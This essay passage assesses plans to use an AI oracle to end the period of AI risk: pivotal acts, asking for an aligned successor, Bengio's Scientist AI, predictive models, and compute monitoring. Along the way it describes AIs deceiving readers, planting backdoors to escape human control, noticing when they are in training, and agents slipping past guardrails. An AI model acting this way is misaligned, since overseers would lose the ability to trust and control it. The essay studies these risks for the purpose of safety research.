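The critic answers that Bensinger and Yudkowsky keep treating continuous quantities as if they had only two values. They divide AI systems into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. They then apply the same division to other things, such as tools for inspecting AI, which they treat as working on weak systems and failing on strong ones. This is a fair objection to the claim that no weak pivotal acts exist, which would be less persuasive if usefulness and danger both rose gradually and at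 different rates. The critic agrees that people should say what safe end state they are aiming for, but disputes that small changes generally fail to add up.

Analogies to power stations or to evolution can't settle this disagreement. But if small changes can add up, the users of an oracle could ask for twenty modest answers that together give them enough power to end the period. Premise 3 would then no longer apply, because a collection can be powerful even though no item in it is an AI or needs one. The argument works only if the power has to come from a single answer. Its defenders can reply that nineteen good measures achieve little if they leave a gap that one determined company can use. That is a reason to examine the whole collection carefully, but it doesn't show that the missing measure must be about AI design.

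### The power that states already have

Premise 2 is that the answer must give its holders far more power than present tools do. But governments can already inspect data centres, seize chips and imprison people who break the law. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes Mayer argues that a pivotal act doesn't require anyone to take over the world. A global institution that could regulate AI effectively would count, and so would eating ten bananas in a minute, if that somehow prevented a misaligned AI. Mayer adds that preventing a misaligned AI takes a great deal of control over the world. But existing states could have that control if they acted together.

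The obvious reply is that if existing power were enough, nobody would need an oracle. What the oracle has to supply depends on what is missing. If governments lack the will to act, the users might ask how to persuade them. An oracle that could reliably change governments' minds would have a new and alarming power, so this case supports premise 2. If governments are willing to act but can't tell who is breaking an agreement, they may need only a reliable method of inspection. The method could be a modest invention, and the governments would supply the force.

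This objection is less convincing if, as Yudkowsky expects, less and less powerful groups become able to build dangerous AI. Inspectors can visit a few hundred large data centres, but they would need far greater powers to control what people do with ordinary computers. Existing states are therefore most likely to be able to enforce controls while dangerous AI still requires large, conspicuous facilities.

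### What would refute premises 3 and 4

Premise 3 covers anything that is an AI or needs an AI to design or run it. Including "design" makes the premise too broad, because in these plans the oracle is itself an AI and does the designing. If a device needs an AI only for its design, the oracle can give users a blueprint that teaches them nothing about how to build an AI. The argument needs the stronger claim that the finished thing is an AI or can't run without one.

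Some examples fit this stronger claim. Machines that hunt down every graphics processor would have to cope with a complicated and hostile world, and Bob's example of a useful request is for a nanotechnological system that is "intelligent" as well as directed. A brain scanner is a harder case for the argument, since it might run on ordinary software once someone had worked out how to build it. The best tests of premise 3 are therefore whole-brain emulation, the enhancement of human intelligence, and systems that detect dangerous projects using human inspectors and simple instruments.

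The main test of premise 4 is a request for an aligned successor, where the answer is clearly about AI. The premise would fail if the oracle could explain how to aim an AI without explaining how to make one more powerful, or if a thief couldn't separate the successor's abilities from its aims. *AGI Ruin* gives some reason to doubt that such an answer would be harmless. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, and thinks people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Someone who ignored the chapters on alignment might use the same book to build an unaligned one even sooner.

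### Three strengths of the conclusion

People can draw three conclusions from this argument, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that every possible plan for ending the period of AI danger with an oracle needs a dangerous answer. A single counterexample would refute it, even one that nobody has thought of yet. *AGI Ruin* uses equally strong language when it denies that any weak pivotal act exists, but it supports this with an informal argument about how much power it takes to stop everyone else, not a proof. That argument also concerns weak AIs rather than harmless answers.

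A more cautious conclusion is that every known plan needs a dangerous answer. Yudkowsky comes closer to this a few paragraphs later, where he writes that pivotal weak acts "aren't known", and that people have looked for them. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people looked and how hard. People are still making suggestions. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index includes a 2022 post on pivotal acts from AIs that do mathematics, and the Alignment Forum's index of the same name includes one on bacteria that decompose metal. A title doesn't show that a plan works, but anyone who claims that all known plans fail has to examine these too.

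The weakest conclusion is that most known plans need a dangerous answer. The morals at the end of the Arbital dialogue are worded about this strongly. They are that a restricted AI "often" turns out to have no obvious use, and that people should say exactly how they intend to save the world with one, because the details will often reveal that the plan is unsafe or useless. This is good advice even if the four premises have exceptions. But the weakest conclusion gives much less reason to abandon oracles than stronger conclusions would, since a group with an oracle needs only one plan that works.

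## Asking for the design of an aligned successor

A group that needs only one working plan might start with the most ambitious one and ask the oracle how to build an aligned successor. The successor could then do whatever else is needed to end the acute risk period, so the users would not have to work that out themselves. How dangerous the answer has to be depends on how much of the design the users leave to the oracle.

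### Yudkowsky's argument from 2008

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that building the oracle would be as hard as building the AI its users wanted to ask about, which would make this plan pointless even if nobody ever leaked an answer. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he imagines asking an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He says that an oracle able to answer this question must be "FAI-complete". "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his term at the time for an AI that shares human values. The phrase is based on "AI-complete", which computer scientists use for a problem that would take an AI with the full range of human abilities to solve.

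He makes the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

1. Nobody can define "the right thing" precisely, so the users have to rely on the oracle to work out what they mean.
2. The oracle can return the correct code only if it works this out accurately, even for situations its users have never thought about.
3. It also has to find a program that meets this standard among a vast number that don't, so the standard has to guide its search.
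4. A machine that reliably searches according to human values is already a Friendly AI, or very nearly one.

If all four are true, the builders have to solve the alignment problem before they can ask the oracle for the solution. Yudkowsky also wonders why such a machine would need people to question it, since it would know which questions they should ask. One commenter similarly argues that a useful oracle has to get closer to the target than people can, but that an oracle able to reach it would already be a Friendly AI.

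In a comment that appears to be his, Yudkowsky says that he reconsiders the idea of building an oracle every year or so, because Bostrom thinks it might be important, and asks how much safer it would make things. He does not claim that nobody could build one, but he thinks the builders would still have to do all the theoretical work.

### Knowing a standard without pursuing it

The fourth premise is the weakest. An atheist historian can explain what a medieval bishop would have counted as a sin, and could draft a rule of conduct the bishop would approve, without wanting anyone to live by it. Likewise, an oracle might know which program would do what the oracle's users want, and tell them, without caring whether anyone runs it.

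In the comments on the 2008 essay, a reader whom others call Shane describes a machine of this kind. It takes in data, updates an enormous table of probabilities and halts. He compares it to a file compression program, because good compression depends on good prediction. The machine never tries to get more data or computing power. Shane thinks the danger comes from its users, who might notice that its predictions would improve if they let it collect its own data.

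A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, concedes that such a machine may be possible but argues that to predict the world, it has to model the things in it, and some are programs. If someone asks what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the machine may have to run one internally. That AI could then try to tempt or deceive whoever reads the output.

Shane's machine doesn't refute the second premise either, because its users still have to get its knowledge out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains this with an example from Christiano and others. Suppose a machine predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that makes the diamond seem to be there still. The machine correctly predicts an image of a diamond. It may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but it only predicts the image. Researchers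 call the problem of getting at what the machine has worked out "eliciting latent knowledge". A machine that predicts text has the same limitation. It can show its users what somebody would write about an AI design, but not whether the design is good.

So a truthful predictor could describe a good design without sharing the design's aims, which means the 2008 argument is not a proof. But the predictor's builders would still need a way to ask about the design itself and to know that the predictor was truthful.

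### Four versions of the question

The users can ask for less than a complete design, which reduces the AI-design knowledge in the answer but leaves more of the work to people.

**The full code.** Most of a present-day AI system's abilities lie in billions of numbers set during training, and very few lie in instructions a programmer could read. "The code" would therefore mean either those numbers or a program for producing them. With either one, people would need to supply only the computers, the electricity and the decision to switch it on to have a powerful AI. Users may also receive such code without asking for it. A commenter on the 2008 essay imagines a farmer who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently, and an oracle that recommends a robot and offers to write the robot's program. Users could forbid all answers that involve computers, but the commenter points out that the oracle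 could then help with fewer and fewer of the world's problems.

The users could ask for a theory or a set of definitions, such as an account of exactly what it means for an AI to do what people intend, and then build the AI themselves. Some answers of this type would reveal little about how to make AI more capable, just as a definition of a safe bridge doesn't explain how to make steel. A theory of how training gives an AI its aims is more worrying, because the same training gives the AI its abilities, and a good theory of one would probably help explain the other.

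People would have to turn the theory into a working system and judge whether the definitions capture what they intend. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to expect trouble with that judgement. He argues that a superintelligence may divide the world into categories people have never thought of, much as people once didn't know they were made of cells. A definition could then look right to everyone who reads it but fail in a situation none of them could have imagined.

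People could ask the oracle only for a way to aim a system they already know how to build. Suppose a company can train an extremely capable AI but doesn't dare use it because nobody can tell what goals it will pursue. The company can supply the AI, the details of its training, and the tests. It needs the oracle to provide only a way to set the AI's goals and some reason to think they will stay set as the AI becomes more powerful.

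The argument that all useful answers are dangerous is weakest against this version. A method of aiming a powerful AI is of little use to a thief who can't build one, and it makes an accident less likely if the thief can, because it gives them a way to control the AI. The theft might even be good news if the thief was a careless competitor about to release an AI that it couldn't control. The bad-principal problem would remain, and the method might encourage a developer who had been holding back out of fear. The larger difficulty is that the plan works only for a group that can already build the successor, and by then other groups may be close to building one too.

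One commenter on the 2008 essay thinks the only reason to build a friendly oracle is to have it review people's plans for an AI that acts. A mistake that would be catastrophic in an AI that acts might be harmless in one that only answers questions, and the oracle could then point it out. Review would catch some mistakes this way, but not all. If the builders had misunderstood what people value and built that misunderstanding into both the oracle and the plan, the oracle would judge the plan by the wrong standard and approve it.

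How much a criticism reveals about building capable AI depends on the plan and on how much the oracle explains. If the oracle only says that the third step fails, it reveals little, but if it explains how to repair that step, it may reveal a great deal. People have to supply the plan and every revision, and if the plan is hopeless, they may not be able to think of a better one. They could keep revising and resubmitting it, but after a thousand rounds the oracle would in effect have written the design, and its replies together would reveal far more about building AI than any single one. Anyone who chooses this version because it asks less of the oracle therefore has to limit the number of rounds as well as the type of question.

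### Predicting what alignment researchers would write

Hubinger and colleagues try to get help of this kind from a large language model, an AI trained to predict text. They treat the model as a predictor of the world as it appears in the text collected for training. A prompt then works as evidence, because the model predicts what comes next given that the prompt exists. If the prompt is the title page of a research paper from 2050, the model should predict the rest of the paper.

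This could give its users the results of decades of research without the wait. The predicted researchers only have to find the answer, even if they could never use it. The paper suggests describing a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. They could then work for a long time without anyone building a dangerous AI, and people in the real world could read their results, though the researchers themselves might have no AI left to align.

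The paper reports tests of simple prompts on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading was changed to present the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model produced a passage that claimed a full solution but contained only generalities. Later models are much more capable, so the lack of substance proves little. The lasting difficulty is that the user is asking for a document that claims to solve the problem, and many such documents would be wrong.

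GPT-3.5 did not seem to be predicting the future either. It often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The authors suggest labelling all training text with its date and web address, so that users can specify a reliable source from a particular year.

Even if this works perfectly, the model can't safely give answers that no group of people could have reached, because the authors want it to predict only people. They put the limit at roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope this is enough to align the next generation of models, which would exceed that limit.

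### Who wrote the predicted text

The paper's main concern is that the model may be predicting what an AI would write, rather than what a person would. The paper compares this to chess. An exceptionally strong game recorded in 1990 was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, the better the research that users ask for, the more likely the model is to attribute it to an AI. If that AI is hostile, it may have written the research to manipulate its readers.

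Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret that would publish a false solution. If users ask for a solution dated next year, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to be the author, so about 91 per cent of the model's answers would imitate it. If users instead ask for a smaller result that people have a 1 in 10 chance of finding, only about 1 per cent would. Asking for a more ambitious result therefore makes the answer more dangerous, even though the model has no aims of its own.

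A model that imitates a hostile superintelligence could give bad advice even if it isn't one and has never seen text written by one. A person who did their best to imitate one would also be a bad adviser. This is an odd form of steering risk, because the answer would further the goals of an AI that may not exist.

The authors draw an uncomfortable conclusion. If hostile AIs are unlikely to exist, the predictions are probably safe, and if they are likely to exist, the predictions are probably dangerous. Without some remedy, the method works only if things were going to go well anyway. They consider several remedies:

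- Users can describe a disaster that destroys the factories where AI chips are made. This makes a future AI less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists and is faking the evidence.
- They can train the model only on older text, from a time when a secret superintelligence was less plausible. The model then knows less.
- They can remove everything written by AIs from the training text. But a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
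- They can split the research into short projects that run in parallel, each of which people might plausibly complete. But they can't feed the results of one project into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself a sign that something strange has happened.

None of these is a complete solution, and the paper's most practical advice is to ask for less. A model that imitated one researcher on their best days could suggest experiments, criticise arguments and write code. This is close to the most modest of the four versions, and the paper recommends starting with it early and asking for more as models and methods improve.

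The paper also acknowledges the risk of disclosure. A model that can predict alignment research can predict research on making AI more capable, and anyone with access only has to change the prompt. According to the paper, other teams will probably have equally good models soon and use them less carefully. A member of the original team might also ask about his great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receive a manipulative answer. A group could therefore keep every answer about AI design secret and still be in danger if somebody stole the model or built a similar one.

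*The case for predictive models*, a later assessment, reports that the ideas mostly did not catch on, perhaps because the paper was so long. A commenter on the assessment, apparently one of the paper's authors, still thinks that a predictor imitating a deceptive AI would be a huge problem. The method also depends on the model remaining a predictor after companies train it further with human feedback, and the authors did not know whether it would.

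### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a different kind of predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, compares it to the laws of physics, which make apples fall the same way no matter who is lying under the tree.

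Bengio and his colleagues foresee three main uses for the machine. It could help scientists in fields such as medicine, act as a guardrail that checks what other AIs propose to do, and help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. The third use is the plan to ask an oracle for an aligned successor. Bengio and his colleagues consider building superintelligent AI particularly dangerous to attempt with AI agents.

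Bengio would change how the machine receives its training data so that users can find out what it has worked out. He explained the method in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Developers would label almost every sentence as something somebody said, and would label as fact only such things as mathematical proofs, scientific measurements and the outputs of programs. The machine would then have to explain why people said what they said. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they belong to a group with a false belief. After training, users could put their questions in the form reserved for facts. They could ask how likely a design is to do what its builders intend, instead of asking what a researcher would write about it.

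This would also help with the problem of who wrote the text. If a hostile AI wrote a false solution, the machine would treat it as another claim to explain, and the explanation might be that the author was lying. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says that such a machine may withhold what it knows but will not lie. It accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

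In July 2026 Bengio's team published a formal case for the predictor's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training has a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe deliberately, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, and training that ignores the effects of the predictor's answers does not directly favour them.

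A crude calculation (not the paper's own) shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose a deception requires wrong answers to 20 questions, and each wrong answer has a one in ten chance of arising by accident. If the mistakes are independent, all 20 will occur together once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, but if one underlying error causes them all, they may occur together once in ten attempts.

The theorem describes a machine nobody has built yet. The paper says what labelling the data must achieve, but gives no finished procedure for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, and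 the models could usually identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could tell when it is being trained. That would make good behaviour during training weaker evidence of good behaviour later.

The safety case also does not cover honest mistakes or people's deliberate misuse, and both matter a great deal for the successor plan. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so even an honest predictor might lack the evidence to judge a design for one. Misuse includes stealing a sound design.

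The guardrail might reduce the danger from theft. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates how much the answer would raise the probability of harm, compared with giving no answer, and the system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set limit. In principle, this estimate includes harm from a stolen design. But if a design for a superintelligence is dangerous in the wrong hands, an accurate guardrail may also withhold it from the people who need it.

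Scientist AI is better suited to judging plans that people have written. An answer such as "this plan has a 30 per cent chance of ending in loss of control" gives a reader almost no help in building an AI. Users could still misuse such answers by scoring thousands of variations of a plan and choosing the one with the best score, which would tend to select plans that the predictor had misjudged.

### From a predictor to an agent

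Bengio discusses a very similar problem in the 2026 interview, because he no longer wants to stop at a predictor. Companies want AIs that act, so his programme would begin with the guardrail and then turn the predictor into an agent. A program would query the predictor about how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to be safe, then use the estimates to choose. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalls that people once criticised the plan because it made an oracle too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio thinks he can preserve the safety guarantees during the conversion.

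An agent much cleverer than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. Part of Bengio's answer is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its judgements is and to reject questions it can't judge reliably. The safety case of July 2026 does not cover agents, which LawZero describes as current research.

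If the conversion is as easy as Bengio suggests, the predictor already provides most of what a powerful successor needs. A thief could write a program that asks it which actions would achieve his own goal, and leave out the guardrail, without ever asking it how to build an AI. Yudkowsky's conclusion that an oracle is already close to the AI its users want would then be partly right, but for a different reason: the oracle would not need to share human values, because whoever had it could supply the goal.

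Bengio is much more worried about companies' current plan to have their existing AIs do the research needed to build successors. He warns that if those AIs are deceptive, they could plant backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in the code they write, which would help later versions escape human control. In Wiblin's summary, Bengio considers it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. Asking an oracle for the full code carries the same steering risk. The oracle's users would at least have to copy the code and run it themselves, but that is little protection if they can't understand it. Bengio says that even a 1 per cent chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable, though he doesn't claim that the companies' methods are bound to fail.

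Wiblin also reports that critics doubt whether Scientist AI would be as sound in practice as in theory, and expect it to arrive too late because the leading AIs are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that his design can reuse most existing methods and would not take a decade. A delay would hurt some uses more than others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that in principle Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for any agent, however it was built, so it could still be useful after other companies had released powerful agents. A design for an aligned successor would be worth much less by then, because its users would still have to build the successor while those agents were already operating.

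## Asking for systems that detect and stop dangerous AI

The users could ask the oracle how to find and stop rival projects, instead of building a successor to deal with them. A monitoring system doesn't have to be an AI, and states already inspect factories and nuclear reactors without one. The amount of AI-design knowledge in the answer would depend on what the inspectors look for. They could track chips and electricity, check what a data centre is computing, or try to recognise a dangerous algorithm.

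### Tracking chips and electricity

Training a leading AI takes an enormous amount of hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as one reason computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest machines have more than 100,000 AI chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. But the paper's list of over 500 machines, compiled from public information, probably covers only 10–20 per cent of those that exist, so inspectors would also need sales records and the right to enter buildings.

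An oracle could help find hidden data centres. Its users might ask how to reconstruct the route of every chip sold in the past five years, or how to tell from a warehouse's heat and power supply whether it contains AI chips. The answers would come from accounting, logistics and electrical engineering. Someone who stole these answers could use them to hide a data centre better, but they wouldn't help anyone design the AI to run in it.

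The users would need one fact about AI, which is how many chips are enough to be dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. An oracle might be able to answer with a single number, but a rival who learned that 5,000 chips are enough would know that the project was possible and roughly what it would cost. The users can avoid this risk by choosing a cautious limit instead of asking the oracle.

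### Checking what a data centre is computing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still don't know what it is being used for, because the same chips can run an existing AI for customers or train a new one. The inspectors want to detect training while allowing customer use, but the owner wants to protect trade secrets and customers' data.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to do both. The owner keeps a record of what the machines do and gives the inspectors only a signed "hash" of it, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the record. Later the inspectors pick some records at random, and the owner has to enter them into a secure set of computers that reveals only the facts both sides agreed on beforehand. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the two sides don't have to trust any digital component in common,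 because they repeat the calculations and compare the results.

Random checks can catch cheating even if they cover only a small share of the records. Suppose inspectors check one record in 1,000, and secret training would require 10,000 false records. The chance that they miss every false record is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

The inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. During training, the groups must repeatedly send each other corrections to the model's billions of numbers, whereas an AI that answers customers sends mostly text. Sending one correction to a trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. Developers might get around the limit by compressing the corrections and sending them less often.

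An oracle could design most of this equipment using facts about training that are already in textbooks. Showing that the speed limit is low enough would be difficult. To be sure that nobody can train an AI within the limit, the oracle would have to work out the best way to train one under that constraint, and that method would be valuable to any company with chips in several distant places. The users could ask for the limit without the reasons, but they would then have to trust the number without being able to check the reasoning.

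### Recognising a dangerous algorithm

If somebody finds a way to train a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, counting chips will no longer help, and inspectors will have to recognise the algorithm itself. A description precise enough to distinguish it from millions of harmless programs might also let a programmer write the algorithm. The users could ask the oracle for a detector that only answers yes or no, but a thief could run thousands of program variations through it and keep the ones it flags.

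MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids this problem by listing permitted methods instead of dangerous ones. Laboratories could carry out medium-sized training runs using approved methods, and inspectors would treat any new method as evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to know which new ideas are dangerous. However, the list also excludes harmless ideas until somebody approves them. If the users asked the oracle which ideas to approve, a reader could learn from each refusal where to look for dangerous ones.

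Inspectors who knew what to look for could also use that knowledge. This problem came up in the comments on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who recommend that the United States and China slow AI down together. One reader wanted to stop researchers from publishing new algorithms, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if a laboratory discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know about it and each could use it without the other finding out. The first reader expected extinction within a few years even then, and defended secrecy as a way to gain time. Someone, apparently one of the scenario's authors, replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous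 AI is.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Even chip tracking depends indirectly on algorithms, because better algorithms produce the same AI with less computing. Suppose governments ban every training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, meaning individual calculations. According to MIRI's draft treaty, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold each year. The table shows how many operations it would take, as time passes, to produce an AI that needed 10<sup>25</sup> when the ban began, if the number fell threefold or sixfold each year.

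| Years after the ban | Cost if algorithms improve 3x a year | Cost if they improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

A leaked answer can have the same effect at once. If the oracle has explained how to train an AI with a tenth of the computing, the leak equals log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years, of ordinary progress at the slower rate, and log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years, at the faster rate. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train with present algorithms, a hundred times the limit. At the slower rate, the limit would prevent one for about 4.2 years, and the leak would halve that.

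Governments could lower the limit every year, but eventually they would have to inspect very small groups of chips. The MIRI draft would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second (a rough assumption), 16 of them perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. The AI that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the ban began would need only that many after about 3.4 years at the slower rate, or 2.1 at the faster one.

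These dates are very uncertain. The threefold figure is an average over past models, and progress has been uneven. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind present language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress. However, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. The commenter gives no source, but if the figure is roughly right, small projects would benefit much less than the table suggests.

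A temporary limit can also be counterproductive. *Slowing AI* points out that a brief ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would hold back the leading laboratories while others caught up. When the ban ended, more groups would be close to building something dangerous.

Because limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve, the MIRI draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and Plan A would try to slow progress in algorithms. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A would rather severely restrict the supply of computing power and let work on algorithms continue. He guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Governments would then have much less need to decide which ideas are dangerous.

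### Ending the period or delaying it

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. If it worked for that long, it would end the acute risk period rather than merely delay the danger.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, gives three reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) to expect that no such agreement will last. Treaties collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Inspectors won't find everything, and better algorithms and chips will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university.

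Plan A estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Alexander's summary, it calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That seems to require algorithms to improve much more slowly than they have in the past. If the secret project could use algorithms that improved threefold every year, then after about 3.8 years its chips could do as much as the whole world's supply could at the start.

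Another argument is that even monitoring that never failed might bring only a delay. *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, originally titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", describes a scenario in which a limited AI permanently removes the threat from every rival. The AI also uploads a group of people who have been enhancing their own intelligence and who plan to take their time studying what goals to give their final AI. As a precaution, they have tried each enhancement on only a quarter of the group, and the most recently enhanced members discover that their values have changed. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude those members from all later decisions. The altered members therefore have a reason to persuade everyone to launch an existing plan at once, although nobody has examined it properly.

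The post's second example is closer to a monitoring system run by governments. In it, the public votes on when to launch the final AI, and a launch needs a two-thirds majority. Supporters of one design have that majority now, but their share shrinks every year. They may launch early because they expect to lose the next vote.

The replies were mostly about the title. One commenter objected that something that doesn't gain plenty of time isn't a pivotal act. Another gave Arbital's uploaded researchers as a counterexample. The author changed the title because the old one implied that launching the limited AI was good, which the author had not meant to claim. None of this refutes the argument that people may hurry even after their rivals have gone. But the post shows only that this could happen, not how likely it is, and removing every rival would still remove one strong reason to hurry.

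Any delay needs a second plan for using the time. In Plan A, that means spending about ten years trying to solve alignment with AIs that are as clever as the most brilliant people and confined to guarded data centres. Those AIs would be doing AI-design work, and their answers would carry the same risks as asking an oracle for an aligned successor. So a harmless answer about tracking chips may only postpone a dangerous question, unless the second plan uses the time for something other than AI.

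### Whether anyone needs an oracle for this

The most detailed monitoring proposals don't rely on an oracle. MIRI considers its draft agreement technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Intelligence agencies and the police would find existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. The draft would also ban certain research, and governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

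Plan A begins with the few companies that design and make AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. The United States and China would trace older chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both could audit. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

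Most of the unfinished research concerns checking what the chips compute. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates a few years with serious effort, and finds that some agreements could use existing hardware. According to *Fides*, an anonymous software project for testing the approach, the hardware firm Amodo Design divided the work needed for Plan A's method into 17 parts and rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track.

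| Task | What already exists | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking chips | Sales records, inspections, power monitoring | How to find chips that a state has deliberately hidden |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Designs and early prototypes | Reliable recording equipment; proof that a computer's memory has been wiped; controls on the chip that resist tampering |
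| Stopping forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers, lists of approved methods | How to define forbidden research without publishing a guide to it |

The first two rows are mainly engineering problems and don't obviously require a superhuman mind. An oracle might finish the designs in weeks, but people would still have to make the equipment, install it and convince both governments that it contains no hidden weakness. A state has as much reason to distrust a design from a rival's oracle as a chip made by that rival. The oracle would have its greatest advantage over human researchers in the third row, where its answers would also be most dangerous.

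The plan also has a timing problem. The MIRI draft would halt AI development so early that it would almost certainly forbid training a very capable oracle. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, and MIRI expects this to require more invasive measures. A group that waited for an oracle to design the monitoring would therefore get its answer after monitoring had become much harder. A group that already has an oracle should still ask it about monitoring, because an answer about tracking chips carries little disclosure risk.

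### Who would enforce the answer

A perfect detector doesn't stop anyone by itself. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country in Plan A would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did, so an American regulator would close an illegal American project. This works against a disobedient company, but not against a government that runs the project itself.

The MIRI draft covers that case too. A coalition led by the United States and China would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. It would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. MIRI accepts that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. A company that owned an oracle could offer governments a better detector, but it couldn't impose sanctions. If it tried to stop foreign projects itself, it would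 face all the objections to one group acting alone.

States might also enforce a limit without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers would sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, and that this threat could deter them all. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* raises several doubts. A state may not realise what its rival is doing, or may know but be unwilling to risk a war, as happened when North Korea built nuclear weapons. Even successful sabotage might delay a project by only a few months. Better detection would help with the first problem, since a state with clear evidence could no longer pretend that nothing was happening, but it would do little about the other two.

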